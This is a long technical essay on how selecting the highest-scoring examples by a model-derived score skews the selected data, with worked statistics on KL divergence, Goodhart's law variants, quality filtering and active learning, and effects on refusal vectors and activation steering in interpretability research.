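# Choosing extreme examples by a model-derived score: how the selected data drift and what this does to interpretability and activation steering

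## Scores, directions and the distributions they are measured against

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, and activation steering changes a network's behaviour by editing its internal numbers while it runs. Both usually start from a collection of example inputs, the candidate pool, which is often too large or too messy to use whole. Researchers commonly rank these inputs by a model-derived score, a number that comes from the model itself, such as how strongly one of its units responds. They then keep only the k highest-scoring inputs, which is called top-k selection. The score stands in for the property the researcher cares about, called the target property, for example "expresses refusal".

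The selected inputs are rarely representative of the pool. They may be shorter, blunter or more alike than the rest. Selection drift is the gap between the distribution of the selected inputs (how often each kind of input occurs among them) and the distribution they ought to represent. Whether the drift does harm depends on what the researcher computes from the selected inputs and which inputs the result is supposed to hold for.

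Suppose a chat model refuses some requests and answers others. A researcher wants a refusal vector, a list of numbers that represents how the model's internal activations differ between the two cases and can be used to make the model refuse more or less often.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, for each token position. This list is the activation at that layer and position, written h. For a single neuron, "activation" means that neuron's number. For a refusal vector, researchers often read h at the last token of the request, after the model has processed the whole request and before it starts its reply.

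The position from which activations are read matters a good deal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) held the method of intervention fixed and varied only the source text and the positions. Across three models, steering succeeded 48% of the time on average with activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the target behaviour, compared with 20% with activations averaged over an answer that already displayed it. Both figures are for the best layer and strength the researchers found.

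An activation h with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector u, usually scaled to length one. The projection u·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of u and h, and it measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, so that u·h is large when the concept represented by u is present.

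One way to find a direction is to train a simple classifier on labelled examples. The direction it learns, called a linear probe, is chosen so that projecting activations onto it separates two classes. For example, a probe trained on activations from refused and answered requests gives each new request a score, and a threshold on that score predicts whether the request will be refused.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time:

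h ≈ b + f₁(h)·d₁ + f₂(h)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called an SAE feature, and fᵢ(h) is that feature's activation, which is non-negative. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active per token. People name the features after training, mostly by reading the inputs that activate them most. Single neurons remain an alternative unit of study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

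### The refusal vector and its dose

The simplest way to get a refusal vector is to subtract one average from another. Sort the requests into two contrasting sets, or poles, with refused requests as the positive pole and answered requests as the negative one. The difference-of-means vector is then

v = (mean of h over refused requests) − (mean of h over answered requests).

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Three refused requests have activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three answered requests have activations (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is v = (4, 0). The first number separates refused requests from answered ones. The second, which might track the length of the request, cancels out because its mean is the same in both groups.

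Recipes differ in how they choose examples for each pole. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses two public collections, taking 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless prompts from Alpaca. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts examples by whether the response recorded in the dataset refuses or complies. These recipes target slightly different properties, so they can put the same example in opposite poles, as when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one that sounds bad.

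One can also get a direction from the same activations by taking the weights of a trained classifier, or by running principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared both with the mean difference on a Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with the mean difference gave 90% accuracy, against 80% for the classifier and 64% for principal component analysis on the differences. They also proved that the mean difference is the best choice in one sense. For pairs of positive and negative activations, h₊ and h₋, it is the constant vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared distance left after shifting each negative activation by v. This is because the mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance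 to them. The average is taken over a particular distribution of pairs, so the best vector can change when the distribution does.

Steering adds the vector to the model's activations during a run:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. A positive α should push the model towards refusing, and a negative α towards complying. Values of α are only comparable between vectors of equal length, so researchers often scale v to length one first. The same vector can also be used to take measurements without intervening. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes directions that work as classifiers when activations are projected onto them, and that steer the model when added to its activations.

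In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of behaviours and found several where it moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. They suspected that some vectors had picked up incidental features of the examples along with the behaviour, which is a reason to choose those examples carefully.

### Which scores people use, and why

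Almost any number that a model yields for an input can serve as a ranking. The common ones are these:

| Score | What it measures | What it might stand in for when studying refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron or feature activation | How strongly one unit responds to the input | Presence of the concept that people attach to the unit |
| Projection on a direction | How far the activation lies along u | How strongly the input evokes refusal |
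| Likelihood of a text | The probability the model assigns to a response, given the request | How familiar the refusal is, or whether the model trained on it |
| Influence score | The estimated change in the model's predictions after retraining without one training example | Whether that example taught the model to refuse |
| Classifier confidence | The margin by which one label beats another | How clear-cut a refusal it is |

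The second and third columns list different things in every row. With influence scores, for instance, *Under the Influence* (2026) finds that highly influential examples do not always have the target property.

One good reason to select examples by score is to get clear ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested spam detectors built on a model's activations, and wanted to judge them only on emails that the model itself could classify. They asked the model whether each email was spam and compared its logits (raw scores, before conversion into probabilities) for "Yes" and "No". An email stayed in the evaluation set only if the correct answer had the higher logit. They describe this cut-off as permissive, because it admits cases where the model is close to undecided, and suggest a stricter margin for future work. A stricter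 margin would give clearer examples, but they would be less like the average email.

Removing mislabelled examples is a closely related aim. If the refused pole contains requests that the model answers, they shift the mean towards the other pole, and cutting the low-scoring examples may remove them. It may also remove requests that the model refuses in an unusual way, and we cannot distinguish the two kinds from the score alone.

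People also don't have time to read a broad sample of inputs for every neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Spending one minute on each neuron would take over 5,000 hours. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing model internals, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026).

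### Three distributions to compare with

An input is "out of distribution" only relative to a particular reference distribution. Bodin and colleagues use the examples on which the model was fine-tuned. Tan and colleagues use the prompt format from which they extracted the steering vector, so they count an input as out of distribution even if the only change is an added instruction. Three reference distributions matter for selected examples.

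The candidate pool is the easiest to check, since the researcher has it. Anyone can compare the top 500 inputs with the other 9,500.

The model's training data are harder to examine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training mixtures are usually opaque, which makes it difficult to say what they cover. One exception is Tülu-3-8B, a chat model whose fine-tuning mixture of about 939,000 prompts is public. Bodin and colleagues identified roughly 111,000 of those prompts as belonging to three safety datasets. The fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was built from the same base model, are undisclosed. Researchers can also train a small model from scratch on a corpus they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so an input with a typo is out of distribution relative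 to the training data almost by construction. "Training data" is also ambiguous, because a chat model learns first from a huge general corpus and later from a much smaller set of conversations, and a refusal can be ordinary in the conversations but very rare in the corpus.

The last distribution is the data in use, meaning the requests on which someone will apply the vector, probe or label. Researchers normally use benchmarks in place of these requests. Real requests also change as users adapt to the system, so even a representative sample eventually stops being representative.

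A selected set can be typical of one of these distributions and unusual for another. Suppose a researcher takes a pool of 10,000 refused requests from several public datasets, ranks them by the likelihood that the model assigns to the recorded refusal, and keeps the top 500. Stock refusals ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") will probably score high, and they tend to follow blunt requests more than requests disguised with a story. To use invented but plausible figures, say that blunt requests make up 30% of the pool, 80% of the refused requests in the fine-tuning data, 10% of the refused requests that real users send, and 80% of the selected 500. The selected set then has the same share of blunt requests as the fine-tuning data, but a much larger share than the pool and an even larger one relative to real users' refused requests. It might suit someone studying what fine-tuning taught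 the model, but it would be a poor choice for someone trying to catch disguised requests in a live product.

Changing the data can change the findings even when the model stays the same. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on activations from one small chat model, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on general text, largely from the web, and the other on chat logs. Both were used to rebuild the same refusal direction from the model, and it took more than 32 features from the first SAE to do this better than a single feature from the chat-trained one. The suggested explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE trained on it is unlikely to learn a feature for them. The comparison covers only one small model with one SAE per dataset, and nobody selected the texts by a score.

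### The question, stated exactly

P is a reference distribution over requests, and v(P) is the difference between the mean activations of refused and answered requests under P. Selecting requests by a score replaces P with another distribution, S, so the researcher obtains v(S). When does v(S) point in the same direction as v(P)? More generally, when does an analysis of the selected inputs, whether it yields a direction, a probe or a label for a neuron, give the same result as it would on the full reference distribution?

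In the two-number example, suppose the researcher keeps only the two refused requests with the highest first number, (5, 3) and (6, 2). Their mean is (5.5, 2.5). With the answered requests unchanged, v goes from (4, 0) to (4.5, 0.5), which is longer and about 6 degrees off the original direction, because the means of the refused and answered requests now differ in the second number as well as the first.

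This differs from ordinary sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the search for a model's important components as estimating an average over a distribution of inputs from a finite dataset. If the dataset is a random sample, the estimate is noisy, and the noise shrinks as the sample grows. Applying the same selection rule to a larger collection gives a more precise estimate of v(S), but v(S) may be the wrong vector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this type of error as a mismatch between the estimand (the quantity a method really estimates) and the claim. It also treats the input distribution as part of what an explanation explains. On that view, "the model's refusal direction" is shorthand for its refusal direction on certain inputs.

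Whether two directions count as the same answer depends on what they are used for. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several refusal-related directions that are geometrically distinct but raise the rate of refusal in much the same way, differing mostly in how the model phrases the refusal. A difference of 6 or even 60 degrees may therefore be harmless to someone who only wants more refusals, but it is a problem for anyone who presents the vector as the model's own representation of refusal.

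## What selection by a score does to a set of examples

Keeping the highest-scoring inputs means cutting the pool off at some score t and discarding everything below it. Take the candidate pool as the reference distribution, and write P(x) for the chance of drawing input x from it. Let s(x) be the score of x and q the fraction of the pool that scores at least t. The selected distribution is the pool conditioned on passing the threshold:

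S(x) = P(x)/q if s(x) ≥ t, and S(x) = 0 otherwise.

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to one again. Every input that passes becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so if one of them was twice as common as another in the pool, it is still twice as common in the selected set.

Top-k selection fixes the number of inputs instead of the threshold, so the threshold depends on which inputs are in the pool. This hardly matters for the top 500 of 10,000, but it can matter for the top 5. Bodin and colleagues prove a result about selection at a fixed threshold and warn that its conditions need to be checked separately for top-k selection.

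A standard measure of how far S is from P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(S(x)/P(x)) over inputs drawn from S. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here the ratio S(x)/P(x) equals 1/q for every selected input, so the average is simply

KL(S‖P) = log(1/q).

Keeping the top 10% puts the selected set 2.3 nats from the pool, and keeping the top 1% puts it 4.6 nats away. The second figure is log(100), because each example above the 1% threshold is 100 times as likely to be picked in a random draw from the selected set as in one from the whole pool.

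The formula holds for any pool and any score that is a fixed function of the input, so we can't use it to tell what kind of drift has occurred. Suppose someone scores each request by hashing its text to an arbitrary number and keeps the top 1%. The divergence is still 4.6 nats, but apart from sampling noise, the selected requests have the same average length, share of blunt requests and mean activation as the pool. For any property of the inputs, the divergence between its distribution in the selected set and in the pool is between zero and log(1/q). Similarly, no kind of input can become more than 1/q times as common. If disguised requests make up 0.2% of the pool, they make up at most 2% of the top 10%, and they may be missing altogether.

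In the opposite direction, KL(P‖S) is infinite, because S gives zero probability to inputs in the pool that score below the threshold. Reweighting the selected examples cannot recover those inputs.

### Rare inputs, foreign inputs and absent inputs

The selected inputs are all real members of the pool, but as a set they can be out of distribution because selection changes how often each kind of input appears. For example, if an extremely blunt request turns up once in a thousand inputs, a large random sample would include some at about that rate. Selecting the top 1% by score can make such requests up to 100 times as common.

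Matters are different when the pool mixes several sources. Bodin and colleagues consider a pool in which a share π of the examples comes from the model's fine-tuning data and the rest from elsewhere. If selection keeps a fraction a of the fine-tuning examples and a fraction b of the others, the share of fine-tuning examples among those selected becomes

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

In their example, half the pool is fine-tuning data, and selection keeps 80% of it and 10% of the rest, so the share of fine-tuning data rises from 50% to 89%. This drift away from the pool is intended, since the researcher wants examples that represent the fine-tuning data. They prove that such selection brings the mean activation of a class closer to its mean in the fine-tuning data. In the example, the bias falls to 22% of its original size. The proof assumes that selection leaves the mean of each source unchanged,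 so fine-tuning examples with high scores must have the same average activation as fine-tuning examples in general. This strong assumption fails whenever the score correlates with the activations within a source.

A foreign source can also supply much of the top of a ranking even if its scores are no higher on average. Suppose 99% of a pool has normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and the other 1% comes from a different source with normally distributed scores that have the same mean but standard deviation 2. The small source supplies about 12% of the pool's top 1% and half of its top 0.1%. In a real pool, the small source could be corrupted text, text in another language or templated prompts.

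An input has no support in the pool if the pool gives it zero probability. No threshold can select such an input, even if it would score very high, as a string of random characters might. Finding it requires a procedure that constructs inputs, for instance by optimising text to raise the score. An input in the pool can still lack support in another reference distribution. For example, the pool may contain garbled web text that no user of a chat product would ever send.

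### How far the averages move

The effect of selection on an average takes three steps to derive. Suppose that the activation h and the score s are jointly Gaussian across the pool. Then the average activation of the inputs with a given score changes along a straight line as the score changes:

E[h | s] = mean(h) + (Cov(h, s)/Var(s)) · (s − mean(s)).

Cov(h, s) is a vector here, with one covariance for each entry of the activation. Next, average both sides over the selected inputs. The only quantity that selection changes on the right is s − mean(s), and its average over the selected inputs is sd(s)·m(q), where sd(s) is the standard deviation of the score in the pool and m(q) is the mean of a standard normal variable restricted to its top fraction q. Substituting gives

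shift in the mean of h = (Cov(h, s)/sd(s)) · m(q).

The last factor is m(q) = φ(z)/q, where z is the point that cuts off the top fraction q and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

| Fraction kept | KL divergence from the pool (nats) | m(q), in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 1.10 | 1.091 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 1.755 |
| Top 5% | 3.00 | 2.063 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 2.665 |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.367 |

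Even mild selection moves the averages considerably. The top third of examples already averages 1.09 standard deviations above the overall mean. Narrowing from there to the top 1% discards 97% of the remaining examples but adds only another 1.57 standard deviations.

Selection shifts the average of a property by the property's correlation with the score multiplied by m(q), measured in the property's own standard deviations. If the length of a request has a correlation of −0.5 with the score, the top 1% of requests are on average 1.33 standard deviations shorter than the pool. The same formula applies to the target property and to every other property, so length, bluntness, topic, punctuation and language all shift in proportion to their correlation with the score, even if they are unrelated to what the researcher wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example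 from the training of chat models. Longer answers may tend to be better because both length and quality come from having more to say. If a scoring model learns to use length as a cue, selecting by its score yields longer answers that are no better.

When the score is the projection of the activation h on a direction u, selection moves the mean along Cov(h)·u, not just along u. Here Cov(h) is the matrix of covariances between the entries of h. For example, if h has two entries, each with variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the score is the first entry, then the mean of the top 1% is 2.67 higher on the first entry and 1.60 higher on the second. A direction recovered from the selected examples can include the shift in the second entry.

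Selected examples also vary less than the pool does. In the top 1%, the variance of the score is about 10% of its value in the pool, but a property that has a correlation of 0.5 with the score keeps 77% of its variance. The requests in the earlier example would therefore still vary widely in length, though they would be much shorter on average.

Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, but the formula still holds if the average of h is a linear function of s and we replace m(q) with the actual mean of the selected scores, measured in standard deviations from the pool mean. It fails for properties whose relationship to s changes near the top of the range. Without any assumption about the distributions, selection can move the mean of a property by at most √((1 − q)/q) of its standard deviations. For the top 1%, this limit is 9.95, compared with a shift of 2.67 in the Gaussian case. Distributions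 with a few very extreme values come closest to this limit.

### The target and the error

A score s can be split into the target property g and everything else that raises or lowers the score, the error e:

s = g + e.

Suppose that g and e are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the target, which many people would consider good. Its standard deviation is √2 times that of the target, so by the formula above, the top 1% of examples average 2.67/√2 = 1.88 standard deviations above the mean on the target. They are equally extreme on the error, which the researcher did not intend to select for.

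A better score reduces the problem only slowly. If the error has only a quarter of the target's variance, the correlation between score and target rises to 0.89. The top 1% of examples by score then average 2.38 standard deviations above the mean on the target, but their error is still, on average, 1.19 of its own standard deviations above its mean.

Unless randomness is deliberately added, a model gives the same input the same score every time, so the error in a score comes from real characteristics of the input, such as stock wording. The selected examples have those characteristics, and anything computed from the examples will reflect them. Random error would be fairly harmless here because it would be unrelated to what the examples contain.

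Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The law's best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their setting closely matches top-k selection. Someone who cannot observe the goal admits only the states of the world in which a proxy M meets a chosen threshold. In the simple model of the regressional form, M equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Raising the threshold still raises the goal on average, but by less than it raises the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

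According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the regressional form seems the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. For instance, if the target and the error have equal variance, we expect half of an input's excess score to come from the target and can lower our estimate to match. This correction improves estimates of how strongly the selected inputs express the property, but it doesn't help when averaging their activations, because the error is still in the examples.

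Ranking also becomes less informative near the top. In the equal-variance case, the correlation between score and target is 0.71 across the pool, but only about 0.30 within the top 1%. Ranking first rather than fiftieth out of 10,000 is therefore only weak evidence that an input is a better example of refusal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that for Gaussian variables this correlation falls to zero as the threshold rises, and calls the effect benign as long as the target keeps rising.

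They also drop the assumption that target and error are independent. With Gaussian variables, the target among the selected inputs grows in proportion to the threshold, with the coefficient

(Var(g) + Cov(g, e)) / (Var(g) + Var(e) + 2Cov(g, e)).

Their result requires the target to vary more than the error. If instead the target has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the coefficient is −0.25, so the inputs with the highest scores have less of the target property than the average input. Something like this could happen when a refusal score responds mostly to alarming words and the most alarming words in the pool come from harmless questions about films and history.

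### When stricter selection stops helping

In the Gaussian case with independent error, a stricter threshold always raises the selected inputs' average on the target. This result depends on how the error's most extreme values are distributed. Suppose 99% of inputs have no error, and the remaining 1%, chosen without regard to the target, have a glitch that adds 10 standard deviations to their score. The top 10% of the pool contains all of the glitched inputs and the best of the others, and its average on the target is 1.62 standard deviations. The top 1% consists almost entirely of glitched inputs, so its average on the target is zero, the same as a random sample's.

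*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens in the limit. The paper is mainly about training language models with a learned reward, but two of its theorems concern plain selection above a threshold. Both theorems assume that the target and the error are independent and that the target has a finite mean.

The bad outcome requires a heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values die away more slowly than any exponential curve. More precisely, the error must be subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent draws is huge, one draw almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The target's tail must also be lighter than the error's by a factor that grows faster than the threshold. Under these conditions, the average target among the selected inputs falls back to the pool average as the threshold rises. An extremely high score is then much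 more likely to come from an extreme error than from an exceptional target, and an enormous error gives no information about the target. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although for choosing examples it is only as bad as choosing at random.

The good outcome requires the error to have a tail lighter than exponential, meaning that as t grows, the chance of the error exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of it exceeding t. A normal distribution has such a tail. If the target also has no upper limit, its average among the selected examples grows without bound as selection gets stricter.

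El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study several specific shapes, again with independent target and error:

| Target | Error | What happens to the target as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back towards the pool average |
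| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the target's | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide |

They also offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails, derived for a bounded target and a power-law error. If the score has a correlation of ρ with the target, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify keeping no less than about the top half of inputs, and 0.99 no less than the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few people who rank inputs by a neuron's activation could show a correlation anywhere near this high, so the rule would argue against most top-k selection if it applied widely. However, in one of their simulations where the target and error both follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only when it keeps fewer than about one input in four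 million, which is impossible with a pool of 10,000.

There is little data on which case applies to model-derived scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a chat model's answers as a stand-in for human approval. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and the only doubtful one was the larger model's on random tokens. A light-tailed score is good evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would make the score heavy-tailed too unless another heavy tail cancelled it out.

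Independence between the error and the target is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real rewards violate it. They show that without independence, an unbiased error with light tails isn't enough to ensure that stricter selection keeps raising the target. In their counterexample, the target is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the target lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from inputs whose target is in that range, because a large error is more likely than an exceptionally high target. Tightening the threshold therefore cannot push the average target above that range. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, in which inputs with less of the target tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors, and strict selection drives the target to its minimum.

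Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal form of Goodhart's law covers any case where inputs with extreme scores fall in a region where the score relates differently to the target. It makes no assumption about tails. The difference can arise because the relationship was only an approximation fitted to ordinary inputs, or because a different process takes over beyond some point. Their example of the second is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A refusal score might likewise track refusal well across ordinary requests but be highest on pages of repeated warning labels. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to foresee than the regressional one, since the change can be abrupt, with no sign of it in the ordinary range.

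Their other two forms, causal and adversarial, involve someone who changes the system or games the measure. These forms matter less to a researcher picking from a fixed pool, though a pool collected from the web may contain text that people wrote to score well on a ranking.

### Why the most likely text is unusual

A highly likely text can still be an unusual one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. As a result, about 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads, and a run of 100 heads will practically never occur.

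The most likely outcome is the mode of the distribution, and the sequences with roughly 60 heads form its typical set. The same distinction applies to text. The surprise of each token a model writes is the negative logarithm of its probability, and over a long text the average surprise per token settles near a value H, the model's entropy. A typical text of n tokens therefore has a likelihood of about e^(−nH), and there are about e^(nH) such texts, which together account for nearly all of the probability. Some texts have much higher likelihoods, but there are so few of them that sampling from the model rarely produces one.

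A pool of real refusals won't contain the mode, but ranking by likelihood still moves the selection towards it. If we rank many runs of the biased coin by likelihood, the top 1% average about 73 heads instead of 60. In text, the ranking similarly favours predictable wording, such as stock phrases and repetition. It also favours short texts, because each further token can only lower the likelihood of the whole text. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes this direct penalty on length. Short texts will still tend to be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, because an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many.

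Someone who wants refusals typical of a model but picks those with the highest likelihood will therefore get refusals more formulaic than the model usually writes. Picking refusals whose likelihood per token is close to the average for the model's own output would be better. Some builders of training sets already do something similar. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, mentions a method that keeps only web pages whose predictability, according to a language model, falls in a middle band.

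### Quality filters and active learning

Gao's experiment is an early demonstration of over-selection in language modelling. Developers often filter web text with a classifier trained to tell a trusted collection from raw web pages, and they use its score as a proxy for quality. OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its web crawl this way when it built GPT-3. Gao trained a similar classifier to separate OpenWebText2, a curated collection, from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. He then made training sets with increasingly strict filters, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents. Each set held 40 GB of text, so a stricter filter required more raw pages but did not reduce the amount of training text.

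He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks showed no clear trend, either because scores stayed near chance or because they varied too much. On most of the others, accuracy rose and then fell at thresholds that differed by task, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. The filter drew a random threshold for each document, so it let through some low-scoring text that a hard cut-off would have removed.

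To find out what the filter was removing, Gao trained another classifier to recognise text resembling books. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to drop earlier. The filter had given low scores to whole kinds of writing that are scarce in OpenWebText2, whatever their quality.

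Gao suggests that the fall in accuracy is a case of regressional Goodhart. But in the simple model, average quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score, so something else must explain an actual decline. The error may depend on quality or have a heavy tail. Alternatively, average quality may be the wrong target, because a model trained on excellent documents of only one kind could still perform badly for lack of variety.

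In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) filtered a much larger web collection with classifiers based on several trusted sets, then trained models with 350 million parameters on the filtered data. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions, which dipped at the strictest setting only for the classifier based on mathematical web pages. They also measured how well the models predicted text from the trusted set itself. For most of the trusted sets, this improved with mild filtering and then got worse as filtering became stricter. For two of them, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. Stricter selection could therefore improve benchmark accuracy while making the selected data less like the trusted set.

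Nait Saada and colleagues explain this through the form of the score. An ideal classifier ranks documents by the ratio of their probability in the trusted set to their probability in the pool, so a document can rank high because it is rare in the pool, even if it is not especially common in the trusted set. When they divided one trusted set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. The drift was useful because the top tenth also happened to resemble the benchmark most. Ranking inputs by a probe's confidence raises a similar question about what makes the top examples stand out, and the resulting drift may not be useful.

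Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) give direct evidence in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that style forms part of the error. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score from the best-known classifier, FineWeb-Edu, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of documents originally scored 2 or less but passed a cut-off of 3 after the rewrite. The increase appeared in all 26 subject areas they examined. Some of the rewrites may have changed more than style, but comparing two versions of the same document is much stronger evidence than a correlation across different documents.

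Active learning selects examples that a model finds difficult, with the aim of reducing human labelling. A partly trained model scores a pool of unlabelled examples, often by how uncertain it is about them, and people label only those with the highest scores. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, with pools of up to 900,000 questions, the methods generally did no better than picking questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

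To find out why, they trained a model on the entire pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question as training went on. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout, so the model never learned them. They read 100 of these from each of the two largest datasets, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups, such as questions that required reading text in the picture, questions that required outside knowledge, and questions with several correct answers. The selection methods had picked a large proportion of such questions early on. Uncertainty was also high for questions that models of the time had no means of learning, so it did not always indicate, as intended, that a model would learn something from an example.

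When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mainly these unlearnable questions, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing 25% of the pool helped less, and removing 10% less still. This shows that the unlearnable questions were a large part of the problem, but it is not a practical remedy, because finding them required labels for the whole pool. They made up more than a quarter of the pool. Each looked like a reasonable question to ask a model, and the researchers saw the pattern only when they examined the selected questions as a group.

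## How selection turns a recovered direction

Drift in the selected examples carries over to a direction computed from them. In the simplest case, which involves no labels, a researcher ranks a pool of inputs by a linear score s = w·h, where h is an input's activation and w is a list of weights. The score might be a probe's output or the input to a neuron's nonlinearity. The researcher then subtracts the mean activation of the lowest-scoring inputs from that of the highest-scoring ones. The result generally points in a different direction from w, even though w determined the ranking.

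### Ranking by a linear score

Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations across the pool. By the mean-shift formula, keeping the top fraction q moves the mean activation by m(q)·Σw/√(wᵀΣw), where the square root is the score's standard deviation, and keeping the bottom fraction q moves it equally far the other way. Subtracting gives

top mean − bottom mean = 2m(q) · Σw / √(wᵀΣw).

Everything except Σw is a single number, so the recovered direction is Σw. It matches w only if w lies along a principal axis of the pool (an eigenvector of Σ). This is true for every w if the activations vary equally in all directions.

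Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 9 and 1, so Σ = diag(9, 1), and the score weights them equally, with w = (1, 1)/√2. Then Σw is proportional to (9, 1). The cosine between (9, 1) and (1, 1) is 10/(√82·√2) = 0.78, so the direction turns by about 39 degrees. The first number has three times the standard deviation of the second, so high scores come mostly from high values of the first number. In the top tenth of inputs by score, the first number averages 5.0 above its mean and the second only 0.6.

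Selecting a smaller fraction q makes the recovered vector longer but does not change its angle to w. The largest angle by which Σ can turn any w has cosine 2√(λ₁λ₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and smallest variances along the principal axes. This angle is 53 degrees for variances of 9 and 1, and 79 degrees for variances of 100 and 1. It never reaches 90 degrees, because wᵀΣw is positive.

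The same algebra applies to labels that depend only on which side of a flat boundary the activation falls. Bodin and colleagues assume that the activations have an elliptical distribution and that the boundary is perpendicular to one of its principal axes. They prove that the difference between the mean activations of refused and answered requests is then perpendicular to the boundary, so it is the shortest way across. The axis assumption is exactly the condition under which Σw and w are parallel. Bodin and colleagues call it mild because the axis can be one along which the activations vary little, but a boundary placed without regard to the axes would almost never meet it. For such a boundary, the mean difference would point along Σw even if nobody had selected anything. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, crossing the boundary along Σw takes a push 28% longer than crossing it along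 w.

### When the formula holds

Like the mean-shift formula, this result requires the average activation to change linearly with the score. This is the linearity condition of sliced inverse regression. That method sorts data into slices by a response, averages the inputs in each slice, and uses the inverse of Σ to recover the directions on which the response depends.

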